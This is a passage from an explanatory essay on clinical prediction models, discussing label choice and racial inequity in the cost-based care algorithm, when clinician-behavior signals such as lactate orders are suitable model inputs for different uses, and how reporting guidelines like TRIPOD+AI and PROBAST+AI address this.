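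The published confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the sensitivity gap. About 310 of the 52,046 people in this analysis (0.6%) developed diabetes. With roughly 100 cases in a group, a 95% interval should extend about nine percentage points on either side of the estimate, but the published ones extend less than one. The team also identified new cases from the health record, so it counted people with undiagnosed diabetes as not having it. A journal version, *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*, appeared in 2026.

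### When the label causes the inequity

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of inequity in a health care algorithm. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra-care programs. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score because the algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of health. Training it to predict a measure of health reduced the gap. The problem was the choice of label, so the study doesn't show that past tests or treatments are bad inputs.

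*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examined the case using 48,784 synthetic records based on the original data. It grouped patients by 148 features, such as illnesses, costs and tests, but not by race or sex. The score underestimated illness by an average of 0.78 conditions in patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. This group contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients' records.

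The largest overestimate was for patients who had not had routine laboratory tests but had higher past costs. The score predicted 0.92 conditions for them, and their records showed 0.20. The true number may be higher, because a record lists only the conditions that somebody has found. The overestimate therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that untested patients look healthier to a model than they are.

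Inequity is therefore a reason to object to a model's labels at least as much as to its inputs. Even if a developer removed every test order from a kidney disease model's inputs, the model could still underestimate the risk for people without diabetes, because doctors tested them too rarely to find their kidney disease.

### Four uses of the same two entries

Many of these disagreements depend on what the model is for. Davis and colleagues' questions about when a model runs, who uses it and which patients it covers apply to legitimacy as well as to leakage. In the earlier example, a nurse checked the surgical patient's pulse at 0:30 because he looked unwell, and a doctor who suspected sepsis ordered a lactate test at 1:10. A model runs at 6:00.

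| Use | Are the two entries suitable inputs? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting intensive care beds | Yes | Forecasts that match the beds used, with regular checks |
| Ranking patients already under treatment for suspected sepsis | Yes, with care | Good performance among those patients alone |
| Alerting a doctor to a nurse's concern | The pulse check is, but the doctor's own order is not | Better outcomes for patients, preferably in a randomized trial |
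| Warning staff before anyone suspects sepsis | No | Good performance before the first recorded sign of suspicion |

A bed manager wants to know how many patients will need intensive care tomorrow, and a doctor's worry about a patient is useful evidence of that. The doctor already knows about that patient, but the manager needs a total for the whole hospital. Changes in clinical practice can make the forecast wrong, but the hospital will find out within a day. However, the forecast predicts how many beds staff will use, which may be fewer than patients need if doctors overlook some patients.

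When a hospital ranks patients already under treatment for sepsis, nearly all of them will have had a lactate test, so whether the test was ordered does little to separate them. An AUROC calculated from all inpatients would overstate how well the model works in this group. The ranking also reflects the treatment patients are receiving, so if a doctor wanted to use a low score as a reason to stop antibiotics, the hospital would need an estimate of the risk without antibiotics.

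CONCERN supports alerting a doctor to a nurse's concern. How informative an input is for this purpose depends on which doctor reads it. The doctor who wrote the 1:10 order could learn something new from the 0:30 pulse check, but not from her own order. A different doctor who takes over at 7:00 might learn from both.

The case against using clinician behavior is strongest in early detection. The model is supposed to find patients before a nurse or doctor worries, when neither entry would exist. Worse, the model may predict a lower risk for these patients because the entries are missing. Yang and colleagues ask hospitals to settle two questions before they deploy a model: whether the information behind its performance exists when staff most need help, and whether the evidence still holds when conditions change. For a model that depends on these two entries, the answer to the first question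 is no.

### When a hospital changes how it uses a model

One objection to judging inputs by the model's intended use is that the use can change after a hospital buys the model. Suppose a hospital buys a model that scores patients to forecast demand for beds. The score appears in each patient's record, so a manager adds an alert for anyone above 60. A year later, nurses treat a low score as a sign that a patient is safe. The model hasn't changed, but it now serves as an early warning system without having passed a test for that use.

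It is uncertain how often a model's prediction is mismatched to its use, but the cost algorithm shows how much harm a mismatch can do. Predicting cost is reasonable for setting a budget, but using the same prediction to choose who gets extra care was unfair. People who see only a score can't tell which of its inputs depend on staff having already acted.

Banning clinician-derived signals from any model that displays a score for an individual patient would prevent some misuse, but it would also rule out CONCERN. A narrower rule seems better. It would require a new evaluation whenever a hospital changes who sees the score, when they see it or what they do about it, and it would work only if somebody at the hospital is responsible for noticing the change. Vendors could help by listing the inputs that depend on clinicians' suspicion and the uses for which they have tested the model.

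### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask

Existing guidelines partly address whether clinician behavior is a legitimate input. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline, recommends that developers state the model's intended purpose and users, and define each input, including how and when staff measured it. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality, risk of bias and applicability of prediction models, includes a check on whether the inputs would be available when someone uses the model.

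The 1:10 lactate order would satisfy that condition for a model that runs at 6:00, even if the model were meant to give early warning. Yang and colleagues present their requirements on the origin of inputs and on testing before clinicians suspect the illness as an addition to TRIPOD+AI. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI could raise the same problem as a question of applicability, but only if the developers had made clear that the model was for patients not yet suspected of having sepsis.
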